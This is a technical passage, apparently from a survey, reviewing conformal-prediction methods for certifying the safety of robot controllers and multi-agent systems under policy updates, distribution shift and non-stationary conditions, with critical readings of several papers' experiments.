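The planner in the car experiment chose all its control inputs before the run and followed them whatever the pedestrian did. A feedback controller instead picks each input after observing the current state. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such controllers in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The uncertainty here is the error in the controller's model of its own system, and the score is the largest such error during a run.

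The controller uses a barrier function, which is negative in unsafe states. At each moment it considers only inputs that keep the barrier function from falling too fast even if the model is wrong by the full margin r, and selects the one closest to the input it would otherwise prefer. If the model error stays within r for the whole run, the system stays safe. A similar condition on a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the system is from a target state, ensures that the system approaches the target.

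Calibrating this margin only once can make a safe system unsafe. The paper gives an example with a single position x, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The controller's model predicts that a positive input increases x, but a positive input actually decreases it. The calibration policy always applies an input of −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The 90% quantile of the model error over two seconds is 1.34.

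When the controller uses a margin of 1.34, it applies a positive input of at least 0.84, meant to keep x further from 0. The input instead drives x down, and every run becomes unsafe. The model error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, because larger inputs produce larger errors.

The improved update doesn't solve the problem in this example. With these settings, any margin above 0.75 leads to model errors larger than the margin in every run, so enlarging it doesn't help. The growth formula requires κ below 1, but here each additional unit of margin raises the initial model error by at least 2, so the operator needs a better model.

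The guarantee for feedback controllers has the same structure, with two changes. The sensitivity bound compares the old and new controllers' inputs in every state the system could reach, because the controllers react to its state. The starting margin also doesn't have to be safe if the operator can collect the first runs without endangering anyone. The bound still grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the convergence proof still needs κ below 1/3.

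In a simulated pendulum experiment, the updated margin converged to the required quantile and kept the pendulum stable, while a controller without a margin failed. A margin calibrated once also worked well. The researchers expected this because the task came from an earlier paper that used it to demonstrate one-time calibration.

A stronger test used a maze with 17 circular obstacles and ran for 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs. κ was set to 0.3, just below the limit. The margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within about two rounds.

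| Method | Runs with model error within the margin (target 90%) | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Plain recalibration | 87.2% | 100% |
| Update with sensitivity bound | 99.8% | 100% |

As with the quadcopters, the methods differed in coverage but not in safety. The barrier condition assumes that the model error always points in the most dangerous direction, so a run can exceed the margin without hitting anything. The sensitivity bound restored the statistical guarantee in the maze, but the experiment gives no evidence that it prevented a collision.

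### Teams that calibrate together

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adapts the method to teams of cooperating robots. Each class of robot, such as ground robots or drones, has its own margin. Changing the drones' margin can also affect the ground robots, because the two classes exchange information and coordinate their movements.

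Taking one score per class from each mission avoids the problem with the five separate quadcopter quantiles. If every robot must stay within its margin, the score is the largest error in the class. If one of five may exceed its margin, the score is the second largest error. The sample size is the number of missions, not robots. Covering two classes jointly in 90% of missions requires a 5% miscoverage rate for each class.

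For each class c, the new margins must satisfy

r′_c ≥ q_c + κ_c · (distance between the old and new lists of margins).

The distance includes changes to every class's margin. Among the lists that satisfy all these conditions, the algorithm chooses one with small margins and small changes. If no list does, the robots return to a conservative starting margin, so that margin must stay safe in every round.

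The robots can compute their quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. If they stop before their estimates agree, a final procedure produces an upper bound on the correct quantile, so the margin may be wider than necessary but never too narrow. The method also uses the exact binomial rule instead of the Hoeffding correction. With 300 missions, a 10% tolerance and 90% confidence, the binomial rule selects the 278th smallest score, while the Hoeffding correction selects the 289th.

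In a simulated task, three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones carried a shared payload. The score was the largest difference between the force a drone commanded and the force it produced. Cherenson and Panagou used the controllers' equations and known limits on the disturbances to derive gains, or bounds on the response, of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two classes. When they replayed missions with different margins, every measured response stayed below these bounds.

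After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.93% for the light-lift drones and 96.11% for the heavy-lift drones, against a target of 90%. The light-lift margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.159 newtons, while the heavy-lift margin had fallen only to 1.481. The average of the largest height errors was 7.7 centimetres, compared with 10.5 without a margin, but the typical error was slightly higher. The comparison controller's 0% coverage is fairly uninformative because any force error exceeds a margin of zero.

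The formation-flying experiment comes closer to a test of safety. Teams of three ground robots and three drones kept formation while avoiding six obstacles, over ten updates of 300 missions each. The full method kept coverage above 90% for both ground robots and drones. Without the sensitivity term, coverage fell below the target and a smaller share of robots avoided collisions after the first update. When each robot updated its own margin without allowing for changes in the others' margins, the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth update.

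The gains in this experiment were 9.4 for ground robots and 10.3 for drones, and the paper doesn't derive them. With gains this large, an update can close at most about a tenth of the gap between a margin and its measured quantile. If the quantile rises above the current margin, no larger margin satisfies the condition, and the robots must return to the starting margins. The guarantee for ground robots also allowed one of the three to exceed its margin. For a ground robot chosen at random, this guarantee ensures only 60% coverage, which is too little for a collision constraint.

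A third experiment, on tracking moving targets, used gains of 1.6 and 11.6 and required four of the five robots in each class to stay within their margins. The full method again kept its 90% coverage while shrinking the predicted regions. Recalibration without the sensitivity term did not do so consistently.

Cherenson and Panagou fix the number of missions before each round. They plan to develop guarantees that let the operator decide during calibration when to stop or update. They also plan to reuse missions from earlier margins. Their derivation of κ for the load-carrying drones relied on knowing every robot's controller. An operator knows this for its own team, but not for pedestrians or another company's robots.

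## Deployment conditions that differ from the sampled ones

The distribution of runs can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, which is called an *external shift*. Suppose a workshop tests a driverless delivery van from May to September and deploys it in November, when the roads are darker and wetter. Here the change happens once, between test and deployment, and nobody chooses it to make the van fail. Premise 4 still fails, and the operator can't reweight the old runs because nobody knows how much the probability of each kind of trip has changed. But the operator may be able to limit how far the new distribution lies from the old one.

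### Distances between distributions

Let P be the distribution of runs in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. The *total variation* between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max (over events A) |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Suppose it never snowed during the test, but in deployment it snows on 1% of trips and the other trips stay as they were. The total variation is then 1%, whatever happens in the snow. Total variation stays small when changes are rare, even if they are drastic, but it can be large when every trip changes slightly. For example, suppose other drivers now stop 10 centimetres closer to the van. If their stopping distances in the test all lay within a range of less than 10 centimetres, none of the old distances recurs and the total variation is 100%, even if the change makes no difference to safety.

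An *f-divergence* compares the distributions through the likelihood ratio:

D(Q, P) = Σ P(z) · φ(Q(z)/P(z)),

where the sum goes over all runs z, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If rain falls on 20% of trips instead of 10%, the ratio is 2 for wet trips and 0.89 for dry ones, and the KL divergence is 0.044. This kind of distance suits familiar conditions that become more or less common. It can't represent the snow. The definition in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) assumes that anything possible under Q was also possible under P, and snow breaks that assumption however rarely it falls.

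The Wasserstein distance, which averages how far data points must move, suits the drivers who stop closer, for whom it is 10 centimetres. It is also 10 centimetres if the van's prediction error grows by 10 metres on 1% of trips and stays the same on the rest. The *∞-Wasserstein distance* uses the longest distance any point must move instead of the average, so it is 10 centimetres in the first case and 10 metres in the second.

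Both kinds of change may occur in November. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *Lévy–Prokhorov* distance for calibration, which lets a share ρ of runs change arbitrarily and all others move by at most a distance w. Lindemann and colleagues note that total variation (w = 0) and the ∞-Wasserstein distance (ρ = 0) are special cases.

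### The cost of a small shift

If the total variation distance between the test distribution P and the deployment distribution Q is at most ρ, the probability of any event, including a violation, is at most ρ higher under Q than under P. A van with violation probability p in the test therefore has a violation probability of at most p + ρ in deployment. The probability comes close to this limit if the van commits a violation on every snowy trip.

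When the policy or its margin depends on the calibration data, the violation event does too. Clarke and Stellato (2026) prove the bound for this case in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*. They apply it to stopping an optimisation program early, but the argument is general. Fixing the calibration data fixes the event, so the bound applies to it. Averaging over the data then gives the marginal guarantee with ρ added to the tolerance. A calibration-conditional guarantee also loosens by ρ but keeps the same confidence level, because the bound applies to each calibration set separately.

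For a tolerance of 5%, a shift of 1% raises the bound to 6%. An operator who needs 5% in deployment can test to 4% instead, which at 99.9% confidence takes 170 clean runs rather than 135. For a tolerance of 0.01%, the same shift raises the bound to 1.01%, about a hundred times the tolerance. More test runs can't fix this, because even a van that could never fail under test conditions might fail on 1% of deployed trips.

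### Small differences over a joint run

That 1% refers to whole runs, and each run contains many decisions. Suppose k agents each act at T steps. Suppose also that, in any given situation, an agent's action probabilities in deployment differ from those in the test by at most h in total variation distance, and that nothing else changes.

Imagine a test run and a deployment run side by side, from the same start. As long as the two have matched so far, each agent faces the same situation in both. We can then pair the random draws so that the agent takes the same action in both with probability at least 1−h. The complete runs match with probability at least (1−h)^(kT), so their total variation is at most

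1 − (1−h)^(kT) ≤ kTh.

With 20 road users, 50 steps and h = 0.01%, the limit is 9.5%. The shift reaches this limit if every driver now has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of doing something no driver did in the test, such as braking hard on an empty road.

Changes in the frequency of ordinary actions accumulate more slowly. If drivers used to drift left or right with equal probability and now drift left 50.01% of the time, h is again 0.01%, but over 1,000 independent choices the total variation is only about 0.25%. An operator who knows only h has to assume 9.5%. To guarantee a joint shift below 0.01%, the operator would need an h of about one in ten million.

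### Calibrating for a set of distributions

In *robust calibration*, the operator picks a set of distributions around P and a margin wide enough for all of them. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops such a method for sets defined by an f-divergence. The method assumes nothing about P except that the calibration data are exchangeable.

The rule is simplest for the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. In all but a share ρ of runs, a deployed score exceeds its test counterpart by at most w. The operator therefore lowers the tolerance from ε to ε−ρ when calibrating and adds w to the margin. With 1,000 calibration runs and a tolerance of 5%, the margin without a shift is the 951st smallest score. With ρ = 1% and w = 10 centimetres, it is the 961st smallest score plus 10 centimetres. If ρ is as large as ε, the margin is infinite.

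For an f-divergence, the operator can work with a single event, namely that the score exceeds the margin. A proof in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses the fact that reducing each run to a yes or no never increases the divergence. If the event has probability p under P, its probability q under Q must therefore satisfy, for the KL divergence,

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ radius of the set.

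If the operator picks a radius of 0.044 to allow for the extra rain, an event with a probability of 0.93% in the test could have a probability of 5% in deployment. The operator therefore has to calibrate to 0.93%. The formula in Lindemann and colleagues' survey then sets the margin at the 992nd smallest of the 1,000 scores.

This is more conservative than necessary if rain is the only change. Doubling the share of wet trips can at most double the probability of any event, so calibrating to 2.5%, which uses the 976th score, would be enough. The set requires a larger margin because it also contains distributions that concentrate the whole change on the worst trips. With total variation, the margin is infinite at a tolerance of 5%, because the same change in rainfall has a total variation of 10%.

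### How large the set must be

The operator still has to choose the size of the set and can't determine it from calibration data alone. Suppose two towns have identical summer traffic, and conditions stay the same in November in one town, while black ice in the other makes the van fail on one trip in five. A sample of summer trips has the same distribution in both towns, so any procedure that uses only this sample will choose the same radius in both, or the same probabilities for each radius if the procedure is randomized.

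Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, accept the objection that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They mention that an engineer could tune the radius, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the engineer's guess about the size of the shift.

The operator can estimate the distance by comparing a few November trips with the summer ones, though the estimate has its own sampling error. To show with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of November trips are of a kind missing from the test, the operator must record 688 November trips and find none of that kind. Testing the van directly for a 1% tolerance takes just as many trips. Recording can still be safer, because a human can drive the van, or a camera can film the junctions, before the policy is deployed. It works only if other drivers behave around the recording vehicle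 as they will around the deployed one.

Domain knowledge can also set the radius. Weather records may show that snow has never affected more than 3% of trips, and friction limits how much further a van slides on ice. Facts like these bound only the changes somebody has thought of, so they wouldn't cover a new kind of electric scooter.

### Synthetic data for new conditions

Rahaman and colleagues respond by learning how the distribution varies with a *nuisance parameter*, a quantity the vehicle can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a *diffusion model* on data from several values of this parameter. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. In deployment, the vehicle measures the current value, generates synthetic scores for it, and uses them to calibrate its margin. Each score is the largest scaled prediction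 error over all other agents, time steps and look-ahead times.

Generating more synthetic scores reduces sampling error but not the gap between the model and real driving conditions, so the method adds a robust correction for that gap. The set of distributions can be much smaller than before because it only has to cover the model's error under the current conditions, rather than the whole difference between summer and November. The safety theorem applies only if the set's radius is at least as large as the true gap and the planner finds a feasible path at every step.

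The experiment used a target of 90% and simulated a vehicle sharing a two-lane corridor with two others. Across ten environments, the other vehicles' goals shifted progressively sideways and their speeds changed slightly. The nuisance parameter was the other vehicles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment, leaving five unseen. Its scores were closest to the real ones when the parameter matched the environment.

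| Calibration scores | Correction | Outcome across the ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions only | None | Frequent safety violations without replanning |
| Synthetic | None | Some violations without replanning |
| Synthetic | Distance estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, coverage target met |
| Synthetic | Distance from a formula for the model's error | Near-perfect safety, coverage target met |

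When the vehicle replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even where coverage fell below the target. Replanning with 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores took less than half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds without them. The simulation's time step was 125 milliseconds, so a real vehicle might have to replan less often than every step.

The second row is good evidence that the correction matters, because synthetic scores alone weren't enough. The evidence about truly new conditions is weaker, because four of the five unseen environments lay between two training environments and the fifth lay next to one. Where the researchers have no data for a condition, they propose to estimate the gap from pooled data for the nearest known conditions. This assumes that the gap varies smoothly, which nobody can check without data.

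The formula in the last row also seems to bound the wrong distance. It bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root mean square, whereas the correction uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which can be much larger. If 1% of scores rise by 10 metres, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1 metre and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10. Widening the margin by 1 metre could then be too little, although the formula's margins were sufficient in these simulations.

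Success in ten environments does not guarantee success in an eleventh. If the researchers had drawn the ten at random from deployment conditions, ten successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method fails in at most 26% of those conditions. They placed the environments on a regular grid instead, so even that bound doesn't apply.

### Unseen patients

The next two studies tested whether safety carries over to new conditions when the methods' theorems don't cover the shift. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) simulated diabetes care, with policies that recommend insulin doses and meals. Eight algorithms, each designed to keep a safety cost below a limit, learned these policies by trial and error. Each policy trained on one simulated patient and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type,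 without retraining. The nine differed in ways the policy could not observe directly, such as how strongly they responded to insulin.

The main measure was *time in range*, the share of time with blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The researchers aimed for more than 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new ones, where time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. The eighth, PCPO, reached only 37% in training and was two points higher on the new patients.

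Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a filter that checks a policy's recommendations at run time. A learned model adapts to the patient's recent history and predicts blood glucose for each candidate action. The shield makes an action less likely if the predicted glucose leaves a range stricter than the clinical one. If current glucose is below 60, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The table gives the change in time in range, in percentage points, for two of the stronger algorithms and the simple average of the changes for all eight.

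| Simulated patients | CPO | PPO-Lag | All eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.7 | +8.1 | +4.5 |
| Type 2, insulin pump | +13.5 | +14.2 | +7.8 |
| Type 2, no pump | +5.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's summary thus come from one of three patient groups. In the group without a pump, glucose also fluctuated more with the shield under three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag. Still, time in range improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and patient group, and the two declines were about 0.2 points or less. That is fairly strong evidence that the shield helps simulated patients like these.

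The shield's safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1−α, the model doesn't overestimate a patient's glucose by more than a set margin. That assumption is most doubtful for an unfamiliar patient, and the theorem gives no way to verify it. The theorem also covers only actions that the shield permits. The shield makes risky actions less likely by penalising them, but the policy can still pick one.

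### A robot that can abstain

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions. The robot generates several candidate movements by adding random noise to one proposal, and selects the best. A learned predictor then estimates whether the selected movement will press too hard on something, and the robot abstains if the estimate exceeds a calibrated threshold. Without abstention, 8.6% of decisions caused a violation, compared with a target of 5% of executed decisions.

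The researchers repeatedly split their data at random into training, calibration and test parts, and counted how often the measured violation rate stayed within 5%.

| Test conditions | Median violation rate | Splits within 5% | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects not used in calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
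| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Stronger noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues say that the bound survived four shifts and failed under a fifth, but the four appear to include the first row, which has no shift. "Survived" means only that the median rate across splits was below the 5% limit. Under the other three shifts, about one split in five exceeded it. Some of this may be chance, because each test part seems to have held only about 75 decisions. With 58 of them executed, a robot with a true rate of 3% would exceed 5% about a quarter of the time. The experiment is too small to show whether the bound holds or narrowly fails.

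The failure in the last row is clear, however. Calibration used noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, but the test used 0.25. The robot abstained less often than under the original conditions, although its movements were more dangerous. The median was already 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21 and reached 11.2% at 0.30.

Even without distribution shift, calibration does not establish the theorem's bound. Calibration limits the share of *all* decisions that the robot both executes and gets wrong. The theorem applies the same limit to the share of *executed* decisions that go wrong, but this share is larger. If the robot executes 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on the first share allows the second to reach 6.4%.

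Singh and colleagues advise calibrating over a slightly wider range of noise than the operator expects in deployment. This draws on domain knowledge and is practical because the operator sets the noise level. New tasks have no comparable parameter to adjust. When the researchers trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median violation rates were 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup.

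## Conditions that keep changing

A robust margin allows for one change between test and deployment. Conditions change many times during the delivery van's year on the road, and a margin wide enough for all of these changes would be wider than necessary on most days. Conditions are *non-stationary* if the distribution of runs changes over time. The change can be gradual, as when it gets dark a few minutes earlier each day, or abrupt, as when a new tram line opens overnight. Conditions can also change because several agents are learning at once, and this change may never stop.

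Suppose two robots reach the same narrow doorway every morning, and each learns overnight from what the other did. A robot goes the next day if the other waited, and waits if the other went. If both wait on Monday, both go on Tuesday and collide, both wait on Wednesday, and so on. Each robot correctly learns what the other did yesterday, but its prediction for today is wrong because the other has also learned overnight. The pedestrians who reacted to a single policy update followed fixed rules, whereas these robots keep changing theirs.

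### Adjusting the margin after every miss

An operator who can't predict the changes can still correct for them afterwards. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a simple way to do this. Suppose the van predicts every second where a cyclist will be one second later, puts a margin around the prediction, and then sees whether the cyclist stayed inside it. Ordinary calibration sets the margin at the 1−ε quantile of past scores. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces ε with a level a_t, which it updates after each step:

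a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(ε − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level means a wider margin. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so one miss cancels nine hits.

The level can't drift far. Once it falls below 0, the margin is infinite, so the next step can't be a miss and the level rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the region is empty, so the next step must be a miss. Because one update changes the level by less than γ, it always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up T updates gives

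a_(T+1) = a_1 + γ(εT − number of misses).

Since the left side is bounded, the average error differs from ε by at most

(max(a_1, 1−a_1) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 10%, this is 91/T, so the bound allows an average error of up to 19.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.9% after 10,000. An allowance this large is only needed for sequences with too few misses. For too many misses, the same argument gives (a_1+γ)/(γT), or 11/T, which limits the average error to 11.1% after 1,000 steps. The derivation doesn't use probability, so both bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes.

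A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the margin fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. ACI performed well on all 12, while coverage with a fixed level strayed far from the 90% target for some of them, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

### What an average permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it covers only the average over the stream. One hundred consecutive misses in 1,000 steps meet a 10% average, and ACI can produce such a run. Suppose the van's predictions are perfect for 900 steps, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1.0 and the margin shrinks to nothing. If the cyclists then behave in a way the van has never seen, it can miss 100 times in a row while the level falls back to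 0.1.

If every finite margin is too small, ACI started at 10% misses 12 times before the margin becomes infinite. It then repeats a cycle of nine infinite margins followed by one miss. The average error approaches the guaranteed 10%, although none of the margins is useful.

The per-run guarantee that Lindemann and colleagues describe is much stronger than a long-run average. If the operator scores each run by its largest error, a 10% tolerance means a new run has at least a 90% chance of containing no miss. A 10% long-run average allows every run of 1,000 steps to contain 100 misses. But the per-run guarantee requires independent or exchangeable runs, which non-stationary conditions don't provide.

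An average also relies on the process continuing after a violation, so that later caution can make up for it. If the van kills a cyclist at step 400 and the operator withdraws it, its violation rate is 1 in 400, or 0.25%, well within a 10% target. A stricter target doesn't solve this, because ACI's allowance for extra misses is a_1/γ + 1, which permits at least one miss however small the target.

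### Controlling the loss of decisions

Many misses are harmless, because the cyclist was far away or turned off the road. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust decisions directly. A control variable λ sets how boldly the robot acts, and each step produces a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. The update has the same form as before:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

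where η is the step size. After t steps, the average loss is at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

This bound requires a setting λ_safe cautious enough to bring the average loss to ε or below within K steps, whatever happens. The K steps allow for a robot that can't brake or turn instantly. With a target ε of 5%, a step size of 0.01, a starting setting 0.5 above λ_safe and K = 20, the average loss is at most 12% after 1,000 steps and 5.7% after 10,000.

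The guarantees require that a safe setting exists, which is an assumption about the world, although Lekeufack and colleagues claim in their abstract to provide guarantees "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever". For prediction regions the assumption is trivially true, since an infinite region never misses. For decisions, as they acknowledge, justifying it takes knowledge of the domain. Stopping, for example, may not be safe enough, since in their navigation experiment people sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped because its prediction regions left no free path.

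That experiment used a recorded video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians from above. A simulated robot had to cross the crowd while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| ACI regions, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, in all three |
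| Conformal controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.12–1.27 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

With the smallest step size, the controller beat its target for average distance by 1.3 metres and still collided. Even the planner that ignored people kept an average distance of 4.1 metres, so this average is nearly useless as a measure of safety. The controller did well with larger step sizes, but each setting seems to have been tested on only one crossing of one scene, and the people were recorded, so they couldn't step aside for the simulated robot.

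*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) combines the same kind of update with barrier functions to control several agents without a central controller. Its guarantee has the same form and also assumes that a safe setting exists. The bound holds for every sequence of predictions and outcomes, but it limits only the average loss, so by itself it doesn't rule out a large loss at any one step.

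Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot that picks items from a conveyor belt. The controller adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at or below 5% on average, and it succeeded over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each. An average is the right measure here because a dropped item does little harm and doesn't affect the next grasp.

### Eight agents whose behaviour drifts

ACI's step size suits one speed of change. A later method, DtACI, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and gives more influence to those that have recently done well. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) also adapts the shape of the prediction region. For example, a drone in a steady wind errs mostly in one direction, so a circle wide enough to cover its errors wastes most of its area.

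Changing the shape changes every score, so the old threshold no longer fits. AdaptNC therefore replays recent observations with the new shape and recalculates the threshold before continuing.

In the multi-agent experiment, eight simulated agents moved through a shared space, each using information from others within a radius that gradually grew. This changed how the agents moved. In one of the other two experiments, a drone's motors wore out, and in the other, a robot located itself with unreliable wireless signals. Each experiment had 50 repeats of 6,000 steps. The table gives the share of steps in which the region contained the true outcome, against a target of 90%.

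| Method | Eight agents | Worn motors | Wireless signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 3.0% | 60.1% | 97.1% |
| DtACI | 80.0% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| AdaptNC without replay | 87.9% | 80.1% | 94.8% |
| AdaptNC | 91.6% | 92.5% | 90.6% |

One-time calibration failed almost completely with the eight agents but was overcautious with the wireless signals, so an operator can't correct for drift by always widening the margin. The replay step matters, especially for the drone.

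The 91.6% is less reassuring than it looks, because vacuous regions, which rule nothing out, can never miss. Across the three experiments, about 25% of AdaptNC's regions and 20% of DtACI's were vacuous. If the shares were the same in the eight-agent experiment, AdaptNC's other regions missed about 11% of the time and DtACI's about 25%. Tumu and colleagues argue that a vacuous region isn't a critical safety concern, because it signals a change and the robot can switch to a safe fallback controller. That is reasonable if such a controller exists, but a robot in a crowd would have to rely on it about a quarter of the time.

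A single copy of ACI with a step size of 0.01 could have missed at most 10.2% of the 6,000 steps, though staying within that bound might have required returning more infinite regions. DtACI, which mixes several copies, has no such bound after a fixed number of steps. AdaptNC's theorem is also asymptotic. It requires the disturbance from shape updates to vanish on average, and the argument that it does assumes the distribution of errors settles down. That assumption fits a radius that grows and then stops, but not the two robots at the doorway. The experiment doesn't test simultaneous learning either, since the change in radius was scripted.

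### Giving recent runs more weight

If conditions drift slowly, recent runs are more relevant than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give calibration run i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and take a weighted quantile of the scores. The new run has a weight of 1. For independent runs, the coverage lost is at most

Σ w_i · 2·TV_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

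where TV_i is the total variation between the distributions of run i and the new run. Unlike the likelihood ratios used after a policy change, these weights don't require anyone to know how the distribution changed. If it didn't change, the loss is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds in full.

Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.01% in total variation from each run to the next, and the operator has 1,000 runs. With equal weights, the loss can reach 10 percentage points, which would double a 10% tolerance. If each run instead gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the loss is at most about 2 points.

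A smaller tolerance limits how quickly old runs can be down-weighted. As in weighted conformal prediction, the margin is infinite if the new run's share of the weight exceeds the tolerance. For a 1% tolerance, each run can weigh at most about 1% less than the next. The same drift then still adds about 2 percentage points, so the violation probability is guaranteed to be at most 3%.

Recency weights also recover slowly from an abrupt change. In this example, outdated runs still carry 60% of the weight 50 runs after the change, and their share falls below 5% only after about 300 runs.

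Barber and colleagues tested the method on Australian electricity data. Over a long stretch, coverage fell far below the 90% target with ordinary conformal prediction but stayed close to it with the weighted version. But the operator can't calculate the guaranteed coverage without a limit on the drift, and can't simply tune the weights to the observed drift. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that when the weights are chosen from the data, the bound holds only with different total-variation terms, which nobody can compute from a single stream.

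A designer who controls every learning agent could enforce a limit on drift by slowing the learning. But small changes add up over many agents and steps, so under a limit of 0.01% joint drift per run, each agent could barely change its policy. The agents would do better to learn in batches and keep their policies fixed between batches.

### How late an alarm can come

The operator can test whether the runs are still exchangeable instead of assuming that drift is slow. Barber and colleagues mention tests by Vovk and others that do this continuously, using conformal scores. The tests resemble betting on where each new score will rank among all the scores so far. If the runs are exchangeable, a new score lands in the top tenth 10% of the time, whatever the earlier ranks were. The operator starts with a capital of 1, doubles it whenever a score lands in the top tenth, and multiplies it by 8/9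 otherwise. Under exchangeability this bet is fair, because the capital is multiplied on average by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The operator raises an alarm if the capital reaches 1,000. In a fair game, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 1,000, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.1%.

The test assumes nothing about the kind of change, but it detects only changes that affect the scores, and only after enough runs. Suppose the operator has a long record, and the share of new scores in the old top tenth suddenly rises from 10% to 20%. The alarm then takes about 156 runs to go off, and about 31 of those runs have scores in that range. If the share rises only to 11%, the alarm takes about 12,800 runs, even with a bet designed for that change. If a margin's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the alarm takes about 1,770 runs, during which the margin fails about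 35 times.

These delays assume that the change comes just as the betting starts. The capital shrinks during a quiet period, so if the operator has been betting for 1,000 runs before the share rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 980 runs instead of 156. Resetting the capital regularly shortens the delay, but each reset creates another chance of a false alarm. The changed runs also join the record and make later ones look less unusual, so a moderate change may never raise an alarm.

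### Improving a policy while others change

Operators usually want to keep improving a policy as well as monitoring it. Cherenson and Panagou enlarge each new margin by a bound on how strongly their robot team could respond, so their guarantee still holds when the team's own behavior changes. They contrast this guarantee, which is calibration-conditional and applies after each update, with AdaptNC's long-run average.

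The missions must still come from one distribution. If this distribution stays fixed while the team calibrates and then shifts by at most ρ in total variation, the team can combine the two corrections by keeping the enlarged margin and loosening the tolerance by ρ. The team has to collect fresh missions for each update and know a limit on the shift since the last batch, but it doesn't need an average over a long stream.

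Neither correction easily handles another company's learning robots, because the team can't calculate how they will respond when they retrain, and a single update can shift the distribution by any amount. Companies that share a pavement could agree to update their policies only on set dates. If other conditions hold steady, the robots' joint behaviour is fixed between two dates, and the usual 688 clean runs at the start of the period certify a 1% tolerance for the rest of it. The test runs would still expose people to a combination of policies that nobody has certified, unless the companies first test that combination in a closed area where people behave as they do on the pavement.

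## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Premise 5 of the certification argument requires that nobody picks inputs after studying the policy. Another company's robots can invalidate a certificate without anyone meaning harm, but this premise concerns people who mean harm. For example, a thief who wants parcels might look for ways to make the delivery robot stop or crash. The guarantees the operator can still make depend on what the adversary can change.

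| What the adversary can do | What the operator can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Alter each input within a known limit | The usual tolerance, with a larger margin, on average over the unaltered inputs |
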